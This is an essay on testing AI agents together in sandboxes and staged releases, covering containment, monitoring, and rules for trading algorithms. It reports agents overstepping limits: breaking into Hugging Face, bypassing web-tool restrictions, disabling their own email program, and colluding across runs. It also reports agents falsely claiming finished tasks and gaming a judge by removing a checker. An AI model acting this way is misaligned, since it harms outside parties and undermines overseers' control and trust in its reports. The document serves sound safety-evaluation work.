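The problem gets worse if developers use a judge's score to improve a system. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote a group of agents to reduce the number of failures a MAST judge found. Because the judge counted checking mistakes as failures, the program removed the agent that checked the work.

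Rare failures are especially hard for a judge. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains the failure, and the judge finds 77% of real cases, as the MAST judge did, but wrongly flags 1% of clean runs. In 10,000 runs it would find about 8 of the 10 failures and raise about 100 false alarms, so a person would have to read all the flagged runs. Because the judge misses some cases, a tester who sees no flags needs about 3,900 runs instead of 3,000 to rule out a rate of one in 1,000. If the environment's records show the failure, as with a double booking or an unfinished job, a short program can count it without a judge.

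## Running real agents together in a sandbox

Even a careful count of failures means little if the agents in the test differ from the ones people will use. Co-deployment means running the actual agents of several users or developers together in one environment. Testers usually do this in a sandbox, a closed environment where agents can act without affecting the outside world.

Many simulations use a language model with a short prompt. A released agent also has its owner's instructions, safety filters, tools and a memory of earlier work, all of which can change what it does. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in a cybersecurity evaluation, the models' tendency to break into the surrounding computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. Testing the models without them would have greatly overstated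 the product's danger. In other cases, testing a model alone could understate the danger, because each added tool is a possible channel to other agents.

Running real agents can also reveal delays. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied checked every 30 minutes by default whether anything needed attention. If two agents act only at these check-ins, a question and its answer take half an hour, and a negotiation of ten rounds takes five hours. A simulation that delivers messages instantly would not show that such delays could make the agents miss a deadline.

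Running real agents together is too slow and expensive to do thousands of times. It works best for checking whether the failures that simulations suggest are likely also occur with real agents, and for finding problems that nobody thought to simulate.

### Setting up the sandbox

The tester begins by copying the systems that the agents will share, such as calendars, code repositories and payment systems. The copies use invented customers and play money, but they should keep the real systems' delays, usage limits and error messages, since agents may compete for places in a queue or act on outdated information.

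The next step is to admit agents from different owners. An owner can hand over the whole agent, which lets the tester save its state and replay a failure, but many companies will not want to reveal their instructions or models. The owner can instead keep the agent on its own computers and connect it to the sandbox. This protects the owner's secrets but leaves a route out of the sandbox, and the owner could change the agent during the test without telling anyone. The tester should at least get each owner to agree to keep one version throughout, because results from before and after a change are hard to compare. Shapira and colleagues upgraded their agents' software partway through their study, and scheduled jobs that had often failed then began to work.

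The tester then sets up recording for every channel, including messages, file changes, purchases and failed attempts, with all timestamps taken from a single clock. The record should come from the shared systems, because the agents' own accounts may be wrong. In Shapira and colleagues' study, several agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. The agents in that study could also edit their own instructions and memory files, so a tester needs to save these files before each run to know which version of each agent took part.

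Before a run starts, the tester sets the limits that will stop it, such as an amount of money spent, a number of messages per minute or a level on the severity scale. Some of these limits have to work automatically. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic's agents wrote programs that each requested a place in a job queue 30 times a second. One of these programs would make 54,000 requests in 30 minutes. OpenAI is working towards fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

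Finally, the tester adds the agents in stages:

1. Run each agent alone in the copied systems.
2. Run several copies of the same agent together.
3. Run one agent from each owner together.
4. Increase the numbers in steps to the size expected after release.

The tester needs the runs of each agent alone to tell a later interaction failure from a fault in one agent. The nudge test is worth repeating each time the number of agents increases. For the coordinator baseline, each owner's agent can take a turn serving all the users, since some may do the job better than others.

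### Three experiments with real agents

Several groups have let agents act together on real systems, though none used a coordinator baseline. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues ran six agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Each agent had its own virtual machine, email account and long-term memory, and could run any command on its machine. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and shared one chat server, while the other two used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another.

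The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. In one case, a person who didn't own the agent Ash asked it to keep a secret, and then to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after asking for confirmation it disabled its own email program. Simple instructions also caused problems. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept answering emails it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop. Two agents with that instruction might have kept writing to each other indefinitely.

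Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, which takes only one example, and not to measure how often they occur. But the deleted email failure needed only one agent and one person, so a single-agent test could have found it. The researchers also saw unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, which a single-agent test could not have shown. To measure how much interaction contributed to the failures, they would have had to make the same requests to agents that had never interacted with the others. The two models can't be fairly compared from this study either, because they had different servers and owners.

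The AI Village, which the organisation AI Digest started in April 2025, runs for much longer, and anyone can watch. Agents based on rival companies' models each have a computer and share a group chat. In their first month they tried to raise money for charity and collected about $2,000. The project shows what a mixed group does over weeks with real websites, including problems that a short test would miss. But it did not also run one agent alone with the same goal, time and audience, so nobody knows whether the group raised more than a single agent would have. Viewers could also send the agents advice that month, and some donors may have given because they liked the project.

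Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to a controlled experiment. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents bargained in a chat channel without consulting them. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, while in the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The employees later exchanged the goods from one of the all-Opus runs, in which agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

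The models were assigned at random, so the experiment is good evidence that the model mattered. Employees with Opus made about two more deals than those with Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The employees didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of deals almost identically for the two models, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the result of their Opus run, a split that chance alone could easily produce.

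The experiment provides much less evidence about the group as a whole. When an Opus seller gets $2.68 more, the buyer pays $2.68 more, so their combined gain is unchanged. The extra deals may also have replaced deals that other employees would have made, since each item can be sold only once. Comparing all-Opus runs with mixed runs would help, but there were only two of each. Anthropic also didn't test a version in which employees bargained for themselves, or one in which a single agent matched all the buyers and sellers. The single-agent version would have taken little extra work, because the interviews had already recorded what people wanted and what they would pay. Comparing the total value of the trades to employees with and without separate agents would then show whether the separate agents had missed good matches.

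Project Deal was also unrealistic in how agents took turns. The software picked them at random, so no agent could win a sale by answering faster, as businesses' agents did in Magentic Marketplace.

### Keeping runs contained and separate

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from runs meant to be separate. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 such agents had been communicating. That month the UK's AI Security Institute also found agents using accounts and files that agents in other runs had left for them (*Incident Report*).

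Runs that share information are not independent evidence. AISI identified unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, nine of them among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. Most of the actions belonged to a single sustained line of activity, so the nine runs should not count as separate discoveries of the same behaviour, and 21% (9 of 43) should not be taken as the model's rate.

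Clean runs are weaker evidence too. If a tester makes n runs in batches of m, and the results within a batch have a correlation of r, they are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent runs. Suppose there are 1,000 clean runs in batches of 50, with a correlation of 0.1. They are worth about 1,000 / 5.9, or 170 independent runs. By the rule of three, the failure rate could then be as high as 1.8%, instead of 0.3%.

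The tester can keep runs separate by giving each one its own copy of every shared service and deleting the copy afterwards. The tester can also plant a different random string in each run and search the other runs' records for it. If the string turns up there, the runs have a channel between them. Finding no match doesn't prove that the runs are separate, since agents may pass on information without copying the string.

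Impossible tasks seem to make containment harder. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents also broke the limits in runs without that mistake. A tester should therefore confirm that each task has a permitted solution, and give agents an acceptable way to report that they are stuck.

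Limits should also be enforced outside the agent, such as on the network, where they still apply if the agent finds another tool. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude sometimes got around restrictions in its own web tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

Monitoring also needs to be fast. The actions AISI found began on 25 July, but its general security monitoring didn't raise the alarm until 28 July. Staff then stopped the runs within an hour. AISI is now adding monitoring of each evaluation as it runs. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

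Since then, all three organisations have restricted internet access. OpenAI's most advanced models now use a stored copy of the web during training, according to Kitson (2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, reports Southern (2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). AISI now grants access only for a specific reason, and is building finer network controls that it hopes will keep its tests realistic.

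These limits have a drawback, because a stored web page stays the same whatever an agent does. An agent can read a shop's prices, but the shop will never answer its offer or change a price in response. A replay of a past day's trading has the same weakness. In co-deployment, other agents can run the shops, which makes up for some of the loss, but the tester then has to build the shops and choose the agents. A model may also infer from the date of the latest news that it is in a test. Live access doesn't solve this problem, because AISI still can't be certain when its agents understood that their actions were real.

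### Why shadow mode misses these failures

Shadow mode avoids most of the danger. The agent under test receives live data and decides what to do, but the software records its decisions instead of carrying them out. A developer can use this to find crashes, slow responses and bad decisions on realistic inputs, without risk to customers.

An agent in shadow mode doesn't affect anyone, so other agents don't respond to it. Suppose the bookseller profnath had tested its pricing program this way while its public price stayed at $100. The other seller, bordeebook, would have charged $127.06. Every day, profnath's program would have logged $126.84, a sensible price slightly below bordeebook's. In real use, bordeebook would have responded to that price by charging $161.16, and both prices would have kept climbing.

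In the matrix of responses used to calculate loop gain, shadow mode zeroes every entry for a response to the tested agent, which cuts every loop that passes through that agent. Running two new agents in shadow mode at the same time doesn't help, because neither can see what the other would have done.

A compromise is to feed live data into a sandbox and carry out the agents' actions there. The agents can then respond to one another, but people and programs outside the sandbox can't respond to them. The sandbox also becomes less accurate over time. If an agent buys the last ticket in the sandbox, the live data will still show it for sale, so the tester needs a rule for which version to use. Short runs that restart from fresh data limit this problem.

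### Releasing to a small share of users

After the sandbox tests, the developer can release the agent to a few users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar progression for the company's models, from sandboxes during research to closely monitored internal use and then public release.

Releasing a new agent to randomly chosen users is a poor way to find interaction failures, because the new agents will seldom meet. If 5% of users have the new agent and users' agents meet in random pairs, only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of meetings will be between two new agents. The developer could instead release it to everyone in one of twenty similar towns where people deal mainly with their neighbors. That is still 5% of users, but about 5% of all meetings will be between two new agents, twenty times as many. The developer can also use the other nineteen towns as a control group.

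A small release may include too few agents to reveal a failure that depends on how many are interacting. In the invented example of trading agents, 150 agents had a loop gain of 1.2, enough to make disturbances grow. A release to 10% of those users would put 15 agents in the market, with a gain of 0.12. The developer would see nothing wrong, but could measure the gain at several stages and project it forward. If the gain is 0.12 at 10% of users and 0.24 at 20%, a straight-line projection would reach 1 at about 83%. That projection may be too optimistic when agents respond only past a threshold, so it makes sense to expand the release in smaller steps as the projected gain approaches 1.

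The developer should also practise withdrawing the agent. Switching it off may not undo the harm if other agents have already adjusted to it, for example by raising their prices. Withdrawal could also cause new problems if many agents stop at once, as the trading firms' programs did in the flash crash.

### What the rules for trading require

The oldest legal precedent for testing agents before they interact comes from trading. EU rules that took effect in 2018, which the UK kept when it left the EU, place duties on trading firms and trading venues, such as stock exchanges. For firms, the main text is the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the British regulator's version of the rules. A firm must set out how it will develop and test a trading program before using it or changing it substantially.

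The chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* contains several separate requirements:

- In conformance tests, the firm checks that its program works properly with the venue's system for matching orders and correctly handles the data it receives from the venue.
- The firm must test for unintended behavior and disorderly trading in an environment separate from the one it trades in. It can use its own or one provided by a venue or another company.
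- Before release, the firm must set limits on how many financial instruments the program trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it takes, and how many venues it uses.
- Once a year, the firm must run stress tests with twice the highest number of messages, and twice the highest trading volume, of the previous six months.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), trading venues must require conformance tests and make members certify that they have tested their programs to avoid causing disorderly trading. Venues must also offer members a test environment, either a realistic simulation that includes disorderly conditions or a set of dummy securities.

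These rules cover much of the procedure for co-deployment, including a separate environment, limits set in advance and a cautious release. But a firm testing alone still can't see how other firms' programs will respond to its own. The fund company's selling program from 2010 would probably have passed a conformance test, since it read the trading volume correctly and kept its sales at 9% of that volume. In a stress test with twice the volume, it would have sold twice as fast, as intended. The danger came from the feedback between its sales and other firms' trading. Doubling the number of messages shows whether a system can cope with heavy traffic, but it can't reproduce that feedback, because the messages don't depend on what the program does.

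The firm must also test that its program won't contribute to disorderly trading, but it has to supply the simulated traders itself. If every firm assumes the others will trade normally, they can all honestly certify programs that together cause a crash. A venue could run its members' programs against each other in its test environment, but the rules don't require this.

In April 2025, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, proposed replacing the 2017 rules on trading venues, which the EU's legal database still listed as in force in September 2026. RegAlert's *Final Report on SI notification, volume cap and circuit breakers* (2025) summarises the main changes as new provisions on trading pauses and closer alignment with the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. Pauses can limit a failure once it starts, but they don't replace testing members' programs together.

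### Who can test rivals' agents together

AI developers have no comparable duty and publish few group tests of their own. The two that Anderson found in system cards by August 2026 are narrow. The tests for Claude Opus 5 measure what a group of agents can do rather than how it fails, and Vending-Bench Arena covers only one kind of business. Some relevant results appear in the separate reports that Anthropic publishes on its models' behavior between releases.

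Any developer can buy access to rivals' models and put them in a sandbox with its own. But a rival's finished agent also includes the software and instructions around the model, and the OpenAI result shows how much difference these can make.

Platforms such as marketplaces and exchanges are well placed to test finished agents because they already own the shared system, see what every agent does there, and can make a joint test a condition of entry. However, they may miss messages that agents exchange elsewhere. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale might also be slow to report tacit collusion, since it can earn more when sellers' agents keep prices high.

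An outside evaluator can be more neutral. AISI tested seven models, including models from Anthropic and OpenAI, in the evaluation that went wrong, so at least one public body already has access to rivals' systems. Companies may also show an evaluator things they would not show each other. This matters especially for pricing agents, because sellers who compared their programs directly would learn how to coordinate. But an evaluator without legal powers depends on what developers choose to provide. When METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI incident, they received a fuller set of transcripts only after METR pointed out gaps in the earlier material.

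Regulators can compel companies to take part and hand over records, but they may lack the staff to run such tests. Many agents also fall under more than one regulator. A single shopping assistant, for example, may deal with banks, shops and delivery firms. Sharing the work is probably the most practical arrangement. A regulator would require the test, a platform would supply a copy of its systems, and an outside evaluator would run the agents and keep their owners' secrets. For trading, this would need only a modest addition to the existing rules, because venues already provide test environments and could hold regular sessions in which all members run their programs at the same time.

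Joint testing is harder with language-model agents because developers update them often. If ten developers each update their agents once a month, somebody has to repeat the joint test about every three days. A permanent sandbox would reduce the work. Each developer would keep its current agent running there and would have to run any new version alongside the others for some time before releasing it.
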